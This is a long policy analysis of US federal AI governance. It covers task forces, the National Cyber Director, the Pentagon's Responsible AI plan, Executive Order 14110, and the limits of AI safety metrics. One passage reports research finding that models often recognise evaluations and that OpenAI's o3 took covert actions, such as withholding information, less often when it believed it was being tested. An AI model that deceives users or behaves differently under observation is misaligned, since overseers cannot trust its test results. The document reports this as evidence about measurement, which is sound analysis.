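The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum dated 13 October, two days before Clayton's group adopted its charter, and announced it on 5 November. Its leaders are Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Woodward is the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official.

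*The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bracewell, lists six functions. The task force organises the department's civil and criminal work on AI, keeps different offices' investigations from conflicting, and recommends enforcement priorities. It is the main contact for Clayton's Force. It also absorbs an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January, and it writes guidance for prosecutors and advises on legislation. When the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case.

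This job looks narrower than Clayton's but probably comes with more power. Everyone Woodward and Weiss coordinate works for the attorney general, who can overrule them, whereas Clayton's vice chairs each run or help to run a separate body. The arrangement is weakest where the department works with other agencies, because Ferguson's committee on law enforcement also includes the Justice Department. Bracewell says the effect of the new task force remains to be seen.

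### The National Cyber Director, before and after

Cybersecurity offers a longer test, because the White House lost its cyber lead, GAO complained, and Congress then created a stronger leadership position. GAO assessed the national strategy before and after the change.

President Obama appointed a White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009. In May 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the post, which he could do without asking Congress. The administration published a National Cyber Strategy that September and an implementation plan with 191 activities in June 2019.

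GAO examined both documents in *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020). The plan lacked goals and timelines for 46 of the activities (about a quarter) and did not identify the resources agencies would need for 160 (more than four-fifths). GAO also found it unclear which official was ultimately responsible for carrying out the strategy and holding agencies to it, and urged Congress to consider creating a White House post with enough authority to do both. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts, had called for a National Cyber Director six months earlier.

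Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in the defence law that passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The Senate must confirm the director, whose office may have up to 75 staff. The director advises the president, leads the coordination of national cyber policy, and reviews whether agencies' budget proposals fit the national cyber strategy. The director can tell an agency that its proposal doesn't fit, but cannot change the proposal. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, took office in July 2021, but his office didn't get a proper budget, of $21 million, until November. He also shared responsibility for cybersecurity with a deputy national security adviser, whose position Biden had created in January, so even cybersecurity did not have a single White House lead.

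The office's National Cybersecurity Strategy came out in March 2023, followed in July by an implementation plan with more than 65 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. The following spring, the office reported that agencies had completed 33 of the 36 initiatives due by then. That is a high rate, but the office was reporting on its own plan, and many initiatives called for a document or a process.

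In February 2024, GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions to Implement an Effective Strategy* assessed the new strategy and plan against the six characteristics that GAO had first applied to the terrorism strategies in 2004. The strategy and plan fully met four, including the one on roles and coordination, and partly met the other two because they lacked outcome measures and cost estimates. Staff at the National Cyber Director's office told GAO that outcome measures did not yet exist in cybersecurity generally, and that estimating the cost of the whole strategy was unrealistic.

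This is some of the best evidence that a lead helps, since the same auditor, GAO, found clearer ownership after Congress created the post. A named director seems to have been good at getting agencies to accept tasks and dates. But between 2019 and 2023 a new president also took office, and cybersecurity received far more attention after criminals shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021. GAO was also assessing documents, so it could not say whether the director reduced break-ins at hospitals and pipelines, and the plan lacked measures that might have shown this.

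### What research on czars finds

Political scientists have studied White House czars mostly through case histories and legal argument. In *The President's Czars* (2012), Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell object that presidents use czars to run policy without Senate confirmation or proper accountability to Congress. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), describe czars as a management tool, less powerful than critics fear. Both can be right, because a czar who escapes Congress's control may still be unable to direct the agencies.

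Many czars leave quickly. John Love, Richard Nixon's first energy czar, lasted about five months in 1973, and his successor, William Simon, moved to the Treasury the following spring. Bill Clinton's first AIDS coordinator, Kristine Gebbie, resigned after about a year amid complaints that she had too little authority. These are prominent examples, not a random sample, but turnover is high among senior White House staff generally. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution found that 92% of Trump's most senior staff left or changed jobs during his first term, compared with between 63% and 78% in the first terms of the five presidents before him.

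The best statistical evidence on tenure comes from a study of federal programme managers. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis compared the Bush administration's ratings of programmes run by political appointees with its ratings of those run by career civil servants. The career managers' programmes scored higher. These managers also tended to have been in their posts longer and to have more experience of the agency, and both were associated with higher scores. The result may not fully apply to a czar, who coordinates other people's programmes. It is also a correlation, which might arise because presidents send appointees to the most troubled programmes. Still, it suggests that a lead who leaves after a year takes useful knowledge away.

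A lead official with power over agencies' budgets can change what they plan to spend without solving the problem the money is for. A 1988 law created the Office of National Drug Control Policy. Its director, known as the drug czar, needs Senate confirmation and must certify whether agencies' anti-drug budgets are adequate, which is a stronger power than the National Cyber Director or Clayton has. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, publicly refused to certify the Pentagon's anti-drug budget. Deaths from drug overdoses still rose for most of the next 25 years, for reasons that no White House office could control, such as the spread of fentanyl.

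### No lead, a weak lead or a new one every year

A joint programme may disappoint because it has no lead, because its lead lacks power, or because its leaders change too often. A government can name a lead quickly, but giving the lead more power usually requires a law or a president who will back the lead in every dispute. If turnover is the problem, the programme needs longer terms for its leaders or permanent staff who stay when a leader goes.

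The lack of any lead fits the poor results of the 2019 cyber plan reasonably well, but it fits the AI record badly. Somebody held a coordinating title for much of the period from 2021 to 2026, and the director of OSTP formally oversaw most of GAO's ten groups throughout. Order 14409 does lack a single lead for all of it, yet agencies launched the clearinghouse within weeks. Poor results can therefore occur even when there is a lead, and the lack of one does not always produce them.

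In the AI cases, each lead had limited power and a short tenure, so either could explain what they failed to do. Parker had borrowed staff and left after 19 months. Reed had access to the president but no control over departments' budgets, and his council lasted less than 15 months. Sacks was a temporary adviser without an agency. Each problem may also worsen the other, as Gebbie's case suggests, because people tire of jobs in which nobody has to listen to them, and agencies can wait out an official they expect to leave soon.

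Separating the effect of leadership from that of legal powers requires an office whose powers stayed the same while its leadership changed. The drug office comes close. It had no Senate-confirmed director from January 2017 to January 2019, and GAO reported that it issued no national strategy for 2017 or 2018, though the law required one. It issued a strategy in the same month that the new director was confirmed. The timing suggests that continuity of leadership matters, but the White House had also considered cutting nearly all of the office's budget, so weak White House support may also explain the missing strategies.

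The record of the National Cyber Director's office, by contrast, suggests that a confirmed lead matters less. The office lacked a confirmed director for about ten months in 2023 and six in 2025, roughly a quarter of the time since Inglis took office. Yet the 2023 strategy came out two weeks after he left, and Kemba Walden finished the implementation plan as acting director. The office had its own staff and a president who wanted the plan, so it could evidently keep working through a vacancy. That would have been harder for Parker's office, which relied on people on loan.

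A case outside AI shows that a long-established lead can still lack power. The Pentagon's comptroller sets its financial policies, but GAO found no document that lets the comptroller compel the Army, Navy and Air Force to follow them. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* reported that the Pentagon failed its ninth annual audit in a row in November 2026, and that GAO asked for "unambiguous authority" for the officials who oversee its finances. But GAO also recommended succession planning for financial staff, so it apparently suspected that turnover contributed to the problem. It also had no similar department with a stronger comptroller for comparison.

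The evidence mildly favours giving a lead some permanent staff and a basis in law, since offices with both have continued their work after a change of leader. The evidence is weaker on how much formal power the lead needs. A president's support may matter more than staff, legal basis or formal power, and it changes with elections. Reed's council ended because a new president wanted a different policy, and more authority over agencies would not have prevented that.

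## Whether written plans are carried out

The Pentagon's Responsible AI effort began with a named lead, a published plan and 64 assigned tasks, so it comes closer than most AI programmes to what GAO recommends. It has also run long enough for GAO to report how many of those tasks remain unfinished. Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, set more tasks and tighter deadlines but was in force for a much shorter time. Both came after federal AI requirements from 2019 and 2020 that many agencies had neglected.

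### The Pentagon's 64 tasks

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence set six priorities for putting them into practice, including governance, the workforce, and the trust of troops who use the systems. Since then, a Responsible AI Working Council has brought together staff from the department's "components", such as the armed services and intelligence agencies.

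The Pentagon published its responsible AI plan in June 2022. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) describes a 47-page document with goals, tasks and estimated timelines for each priority. The components' Responsible AI leads had six months to report serious obstacles, and a year to report their best examples and their failures. Diane Staheli, the Responsible AI chief at the new Chief Digital and AI Office, led the work. The deputy secretary had formed the office by merging four bodies, and its head reported directly to her.

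The AI office also ran a governing council of very senior officers and officials, which replaced more than 20 separate working groups and forums. Greg Allen, a former strategy director at one of the merged bodies, told FedScoop in *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* that the plan did not specify which issues the council would decide and which it would only advise on.

The plan also provided few resources. It assigned the AI office to write guidance and left most of the work to the components, which GAO notes had to find their own money, staff and expertise. One of the first tasks they completed, appointing their Responsible AI leads, was probably also one of the easiest.

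### Three posts out of ten

By April 2026, nearly four years after the plan was published, the AI office's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete, according to Military Times. The office presumably considered the other 35, or about 55%, finished.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts in the office's Responsible AI division, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026 only three were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

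The working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other work, such as guidance on generative AI and a contribution to government-wide advice on AI risk. The division did have a lot to do. Budget text on HigherGov, a federal contracts site, describes it as chairing the council, co-chairing a NATO group on AI assurance, and leading a federal government-wide working group on risk.

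Four components told GAO that working together would have eased problems they had during the gap. The blog Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's examples in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and while building its own oversight system, the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing. The council still has no charter that sets out its members' duties or how often it meets, although putting such agreements in writing is one of GAO's eight practices.

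The AI office itself also had only a draft charter two years after the deputy secretary's deadline of 1 June 2022, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), a report by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DOD Inspector General. Officials blamed the amount of consultation required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. They also said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the AI office's responsibilities.

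The charter appeared in November 2024, 29 months late. Nine months later, the department moved the AI office and ordered a revision of the charter. GAO had asked in March 2022 for guidance on each component's role in joint AI work. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that guidance and the revised charter by April 2027. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

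### A move down the hierarchy

The main predecessor of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, started in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. The 2021 merger moved the work up to the deputy secretary, and in August 2025 the department put it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the 2025 move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the centre's first director, said that people in the forces would conclude that AI was not a priority.

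Supporters of the move expected it to speed up AI by uniting research with delivery. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, agreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the change had let the office concentrate on providing AI tools. He and Shanahan were talking about AI in general, and an office could easily deliver tools faster but have less time to check them.

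The purpose of Responsible AI was also changing. In a new strategy in January 2026, the Pentagon called for an "AI first" force and said that Responsible AI meant using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A task from 2022 may therefore be unfinished because the department no longer wants it, and the count of 29 doesn't separate such tasks from those it still plans to complete.

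### What ten projects reported

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The survey took place between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included systems that recognise targets and systems that act with some independence.

| Answer | Components out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
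| Had set up an oversight body in their guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps in their guidance to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 (the other three didn't know) |
| Had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| Said that sharing tools and good practice would help | 6 |
| Said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI priorities | 4 |

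Nearly every component had an oversight body or was setting one up, but four of the ten projects had not included the priorities in their system requirements. Including them there matters much more than having an oversight body, because engineers build and test to the requirements. Six projects had found risks, but this is harder to interpret because they may have had more dangerous systems than the other four or may have looked harder.

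Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the six priorities come from a memo, which has less force than a formal department instruction. Some obstacles were outside the components' control. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models hid their data and algorithms.

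GAO says the ten projects can't represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The answers are also self-reported by the components. Nearly all of them date from the months when the council wasn't meeting, so they can't show whether resuming its meetings helped.

### What agreeing to a recommendation leads to

In October 2026, GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

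Older recommendations are a better guide to whether the Pentagon does what it agrees to do. In 2022 GAO made seven recommendations about the Pentagon's AI strategies, and the department agreed to all of them. GAO has since closed six as implemented, in each case largely because the Pentagon had produced a document, such as a strategy, a roadmap or a memo on terminology. One of the six asked for a roadmap for bringing users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. The Pentagon wrote the roadmap, later stopped supporting the platform and met the need in other ways. GAO reasonably accepted this, but the recommendation is recorded as implemented even though the platform no longer exists.

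The seventh recommendation, on roles, is the one still open. A separate recommendation, on identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, is also open. The department planned to assign job codes to its AI staff by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on both subjects.

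### Was the shortage of staff to blame?

The Pentagon case is decent evidence that a written plan needs staff to coordinate it. The plan's 64 tasks were spread over many components, so someone had to call meetings, notice when two offices read the guidance differently and follow up on late tasks. The division responsible for that work had seven vacant posts, and GAO concluded that the shortage had held back further steps to put Responsible AI into practice.

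The shortage may not have caused the whole shortfall. The office had other priorities, and its managers could choose among them. In March and May 2024 it held two meetings on measuring progress under a newer AI strategy, and people from 44 defence organisations attended. So it could still bring people together a few months before the Responsible AI council lapsed.

The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to the presidency and well before the office moved, so neither event can have started the lapse. Either could have prolonged it, and the move seems to have kept the posts empty.

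The known figures don't show when people left or which tasks they had been working on, and there is no comparable division with the same plan and all ten posts filled. We therefore can't tell how many tasks a fully staffed division would have finished. It might have finished 60, or only 40 because the rest depended on components that weren't interested. The 35 finished tasks may well be more than the department would have managed without a plan. GAO could report that 29 tasks were unfinished only because the plan listed all 64.

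### The requirements of 2019 and 2020

Civilian agencies had already shown they could ignore written AI requirements. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They split two of Trump's first-term executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 line by line into 45 requirements, then searched for public evidence that the government had carried out each one.

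Researchers could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the requirements they examined. Of the agencies they checked for a plan on how to regulate AI, 88% had not published one. Nearly half of agencies, including some known to use machine learning, had not published the inventory of AI uses that a government order required. The researchers thought agencies lacked expertise, resources and attention from senior officials.

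The method counts tasks done in private as unverified, so the true completion rate was probably higher. But several requirements were to publish something, and the lack of a public document means those were not met.

For its December 2023 audit, GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official instructions and interviewed officials. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of which were already in operation. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. The others left out items such as a project's stage of development, and two listed projects that they later decided weren't AI.

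By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of this audit's recommendations, all of which GAO closed on the basis of documents. It closed two because of a single memo on staff rotation, and a third because the Transportation Department had reviewed its legal powers and submitted a plan. The fourth was for the White House budget office to publish a roadmap of its AI policy. GAO closed it in July 2024 because Executive Order 14110 already listed the office's tasks and deadlines, but Trump revoked the order six months later.

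Eight other agencies had given GAO completion dates between September 2024 and January 2025. By July 2025, GAO hadn't confirmed that any of the eight had finished, although confirmation can lag behind the work. Sometimes GAO and the agency disagreed. For example, the Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as its answer, but GAO found that the inventory still had gaps.

An inventory is only an output and doesn't make a system safer, but an agency can hardly check a system it doesn't know it has.

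### How Order 14110 set its tasks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It assigned almost every task to a named official and gave most tasks a deadline in days. The section on safety and security contained about 28 tasks, depending on how they are counted, and most were due between 90 and 270 days after signing. For example, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models, and NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing those models.

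Some deadlines started only when another task had ended. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-generated images and text, then another 180 days to write guidance. After that, the budget office had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come on 21 June 2025, 600 days after the signing and five months after the order ended.

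The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had completed all the tasks due within 90 days, and in July that they had completed all those due within 270 days. On the order's first anniversary, it reported that agencies had finished every task due that year, "more than one hundred in all", on schedule.

That is a remarkable change from the record on the earlier requirements, although the White House was reporting on its own order. Reed's White House AI Council may deserve some of the credit, but the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also made AI much more urgent for every agency head.

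Outsiders could confirm part of the claim. Stanford researchers, again including Lawrence and Ho, counted 150 requirements in the order and kept a public tracker. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), their assessment of the first 90 days, found that the government was disclosing more than it had under the earlier orders. For some tasks, though, the White House's statement was almost the only evidence available. Secrecy is reasonable in some cases, such as a study of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

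In September 2024, GAO reported that agencies had fully carried out 13 other tasks, which concerned managing AI and hiring people to work on it and were due by the end of March that year. This is the best evidence that the White House's figures were more than public relations. But these tasks were mostly administrative, so GAO's finding is little evidence of whether agencies carried out the tasks on dangerous models.

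### Finished tasks with unfinished results

Many of the order's tasks were for an agency to propose, report or develop something. An agency could complete such a task in full and on time without anyone outside government having to act differently.

| Task | What the agency did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports from developers of the most powerful models (90 days) | Commerce used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to demand information | It proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finalised it when the order ended |
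| Propose rules making cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers (180 days) | Commerce proposed them in January 2024 | It hadn't finalised them a year later |
| Write guidelines for testing powerful models (270 days) | The AI Safety Institute issued a draft on preventing misuse in July 2024 | It issued a second draft in January 2025 |
| Create a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA (180 days) | The White House science office published one in late April 2024 | In May 2025 Trump ordered a revised version within 90 days, and the 90 days passed without one |
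| Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI (150 days) | The budget office issued it on 28 March 2024, exactly on time | Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025 but kept some of its structure |

The second row is the clearest case. The order called for a proposal, and Commerce completed that task early, in January 2024. But no cloud company has ever had to follow the proposed rules.

### What outlasted the order

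Three days after he revoked the order in January 2025, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

A good deal survived. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and continued making the AI inventories that a 2022 statute separately required. NIST's finished guides remained available, and the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The requirement for companies to report on their most powerful models did not survive, because it depended on the order and Commerce had not yet replaced it with a rule.

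A duty on companies lasts only while it has legal force, whereas a published guide can stay useful without anyone's permission and an office with staff can continue under a new name and new instructions. Biden's officials would have protected the reporting requirement better by finalising the rule in 2024 than by completing several more reports, though Trump's Commerce Department could still have repealed it.

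### The AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 recommended actions, mostly about innovation, infrastructure and exports. On safety and security, it recommends that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks and that the government fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also recommends a centre where companies and agencies can share information about AI threats, and better preparation for incidents. The plan usually names the agencies that should act, but most actions have no deadline.

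The plan didn't provide for a public progress report either, and nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many of its safety items are complete. CAISI did publish an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and said that it was responding to the plan. But it is hard to say what would count as completing the research on controlling AI.

The memo that moved the Pentagon's AI office in August 2025 described the move as directly implementing the Action Plan's instruction to drive AI adoption in the department. Officials later said they were unlikely to fill the seven empty Responsible AI posts because of the restructuring that followed the move. Carrying out one plan therefore seems to have slowed another. A tracker of the Action Plan could mark the adoption item as progress without recording this effect.

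### Comparing the counts

The completion rates differ enormously, and so do the ways of measuring them.

| Plan or set of tasks | Who counted | What counted as done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two executive orders and a statute, 2019–2020 | Lawrence, Cui and Ho | Public evidence | Fewer than 40% of 45 requirements by late 2022 |
| AI requirements on individual civilian agencies | GAO | Evidence from the agencies | 10 of 22 agencies had met all of theirs by late 2023 |
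| Order 14110, tasks due in the first year | White House | Agencies' own reports | All of more than 100 |
| Order 14110, management and hiring tasks | GAO | Evidence from the agencies | 13 of 13 |
| Pentagon Responsible AI plan | The Pentagon's AI office | The office's own records | 35 of 64 by April 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, safety items | No known count | Mostly undefined | Unknown |

These figures don't support a ranking of the plans. The second row counts agencies, so an agency that missed one small requirement is scored the same as one that missed them all. The Pentagon had almost four years for its tasks, some of which involved changing how components train people and buy equipment. Agencies under Order 14110 had a year or less, often to write a document. The two completion rates might well have been reversed if the White House had asked for changes in practice and the Pentagon had asked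 for documents.

A document can meet one requirement while only partly meeting another. The budget office's guidance of March 2024 met the deadline in Executive Order 14110. Two months later, GAO still listed the office's duty to issue guidance under the AI in Government Act as unfinished, because the office hadn't given agencies the template the Act required for their plans.

The framework for screening DNA orders shows that a count of completed tasks can be a poor measure of safety. The framework was complete in April 2024 and is public. Its rules on where federally funded researchers could buy DNA were due to start only in the spring of 2025, and by May Trump had ordered a rewrite. Finding out whether it made anyone safer would require knowing how many suspicious orders suppliers refused because of it, and none of the trackers collected that information from suppliers.

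## Whether AI safety progress can be measured, and what targets do

A count of completed tasks shows whether officials carried out a plan. A government needs other measures to learn whether people are safer, and most of those available for AI track inputs and outputs. Several are useful if interpreted cautiously. But turning a measure into a target changes how people behave, and the best evidence of this comes from outside AI, in hospitals, civil services, aid agencies and an oil refinery.

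### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Whether anyone paid for the work | Whether the money bought anything useful |
| Staff in post | Whether the programme could do the work at all | What the staff achieved |
| Models tested before release | Whether testers got access in time | How hard they looked, and whether the results changed anything |
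| Flaws found | Whether testers are finding problems | How many problems remain |
| Flaws fixed | Whether findings reach somebody who acts on them | How serious the flaws were, and whether users installed the fix |
| Time from discovery to fix | How long attackers have to use a known flaw | Flaws that nobody has found or fixed yet |
| Serious incidents | Harm itself, or something close to it | Unreported incidents and prevented harm |

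Inputs such as staffing are most informative when they are low. The empty posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division were a strong sign that it couldn't do all its work, but filling them would not have shown that the department's AI systems were safe.

A count of tested models needs to be compared with the number of models released. An agency that tested 12 models in a year might have covered every important release or missed the most dangerous one. If none of the 12 tests changed a release, either all the models were safe or the companies ignored the testers.

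A rising number of flaws found is ambiguous too, since it may mean worse software or better testers. Two teams that search separately can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model's safeguards, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but even a rough estimate is useful.

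The time from discovery to fix may be the best of the routine measures, because a shorter delay gives attackers less opportunity. But an average that covers only repaired flaws is misleading. Suppose developers fix five out of ten flaws in 10 days each and leave the five hardest open for 200 days. The average is 10 days, and fixing a hard flaw would make it worse. The share of all flaws fixed within 30 days of discovery is a better measure, because it counts the flaws that are still open. Here it is 50%, and fixing the easy flaws even faster would not raise it.

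Incident counts depend partly on how many incidents companies report. Suppose a country has 20 serious AI incidents in a year and companies report a quarter of them, so the government counts five. The next year it makes reporting compulsory, the true number falls to 12, and companies report three-quarters of them, so the government counts nine. Serious incidents have fallen by 40%, but the official count has risen by 80%. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has been considering mandatory reporting. If companies are required to report, the first year's figures will be a poor guide to whether AI has become more dangerous.

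### Harm that did not happen

Even a complete incident count covers only the harm that occurred. Measuring how much harm a safety programme prevented also requires knowing how much would have occurred without it, which nobody can observe directly.

For common harms, a comparison group can show roughly what would have happened without a programme. Order 14409 has CISA help rural hospitals get defensive tools. If the tools can't reach every hospital at once, CISA could choose at random which half gets them first, then compare break-ins between the two halves for a year. Suppose 10% of hospitals normally suffer a break-in each year and the tools halve the risk. With 500 hospitals in each group, CISA would expect about 50 break-ins in the group without the tools and 25 in the group with them, a gap too large to put down to chance. With 50 hospitals in each group, it would expect about five break-ins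 without the tools and two or three with them, which would be almost no evidence that the tools work.

No such comparison is possible for an attack that might happen once in 30 years. Test results and counts of rare incidents are the obvious substitutes, but people can easily conclude too much from either.

### What a clean test result proves

If Halden runs its new model through 300 independent trials and the model never helps with an attack, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The *rule of three* is a shortcut that estimates this limit by dividing three by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

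| Trials without a failure | Highest true failure rate the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a model with a few trusted users, but at that rate 100,000 attempts by attackers would produce about 1,000 successes. The 1% limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If Halden's 300 trials are ten rewordings each of 30 basic requests, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the limit rises towards 10%.

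The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

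Recognising a test matters more if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding relevant information from its users. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that the model took fewer covert actions when it thought it was being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the fall. An annual scorecard that reported only the two rates could therefore overstate the improvement. More trials wouldn't solve the problem, because even 30,000 clean runs of a test that the model recognises would only be evidence of how it behaves in tests.

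Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that they become too easy as models improve. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's existing cyber tests, meaning it scored too high for them to track further progress. Two models can both score close to 100% even if one could do far more damage by hacking. Testers can write harder tests, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. If an agency sets a three-year target on a particular test, the test may stop measuring progress within months.

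### Why one quiet year proves little

Suppose a country expects four serious AI incidents a year, and they happen independently of one another. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, gives the chance of exactly *k* incidents as e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!. That is 1.8% for no incidents, 7.3% for one and 14.7% for two, which adds up to a 24% chance of two or fewer. Incidents would therefore appear to fall by at least half in about one year out of four, even if the safety programme did nothing.

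A programme that works can also appear to fail by chance. If it halves the expected number of incidents from four a year to two, there is still a 14% chance of four or more in a given year, in which case a minister may well cancel it.

A year with two or fewer incidents is still moderate evidence that the programme works, because the chance of such a year is 68% if the programme has halved the rate and 24% if it has left the expected number at four a year. Three years of data can give much stronger evidence, since the chance of six or fewer incidents over that period is under 5% if the expected number stays at four a year.

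Over three years, though, the number of people and companies using AI will change. If use doubles and there are still four incidents a year, the rate relative to use has halved. Incidents also tend to cluster, because one flaw in a popular model can lead to several attacks. This makes the probability of a quiet year occurring by chance higher than 24%.

### Grading 24 governments

Since outcomes are so hard to measure, some researchers measure preparation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, includes an index of how ready 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the programme behind the report, and most of the report's writers work at Chinese institutions.

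The index starts from 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. The answers feed into 22 indicators, and each country gets a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each indicator. A grade of S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers do not combine the grades into national scores or rankings, which is sensible because the indicators are so different.

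| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Least common arrangement, with the number of countries at S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Government's own AI oversight and resources (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
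| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limits and controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The pattern is believable because governments find it easier to set up a committee than to build a working system for incident reports. The Pentagon's record looks similar.

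The index is also better designed than a simple count of laws. The World Internet Conference distinguishes adopting a rule from carrying it out, so many of the higher grades require a record of action since January 2024. For incident reporting, an A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report, and at least one published record of officials handling an incident.

But the records of action are nearly all outputs, and none of the 130 facts is about whether harm fell. On coordination, a country whose coordinating body has published nothing gets a C, and the published record of a single meeting is enough to raise it to a B. On laws, a country with a full set of AI laws gets only a B if its regulators have never punished or investigated an AI product, while a country with one binding rule for one sector and one investigation gets an A. A country whose companies all obeyed the law, leaving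 regulators nothing to investigate, would therefore get a lower grade than one with occasional violations.

Secrecy also lowers the grades, because "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A country that tests models' hacking ability in a classified laboratory may therefore look unprepared. The index works best as a checklist, like GAO's eight practices, and a government with no reporting channel for AI incidents could learn from it. If ministers aimed for better grades, the easiest way to get them would often be to publish more documents.

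### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

Economists and political scientists have studied what happens when a government punishes managers for missing a target. Their best-known case is the English National Health Service (NHS), which in 2000 began a system of targets for hospital waiting times that critics called "targets and terror". The longest permitted wait for a planned admission was 18 months at first and fell by three months a year. The government published each hospital's waiting times and gave it a rating of up to three stars. Managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, and managers of the best hospitals gained more freedom.

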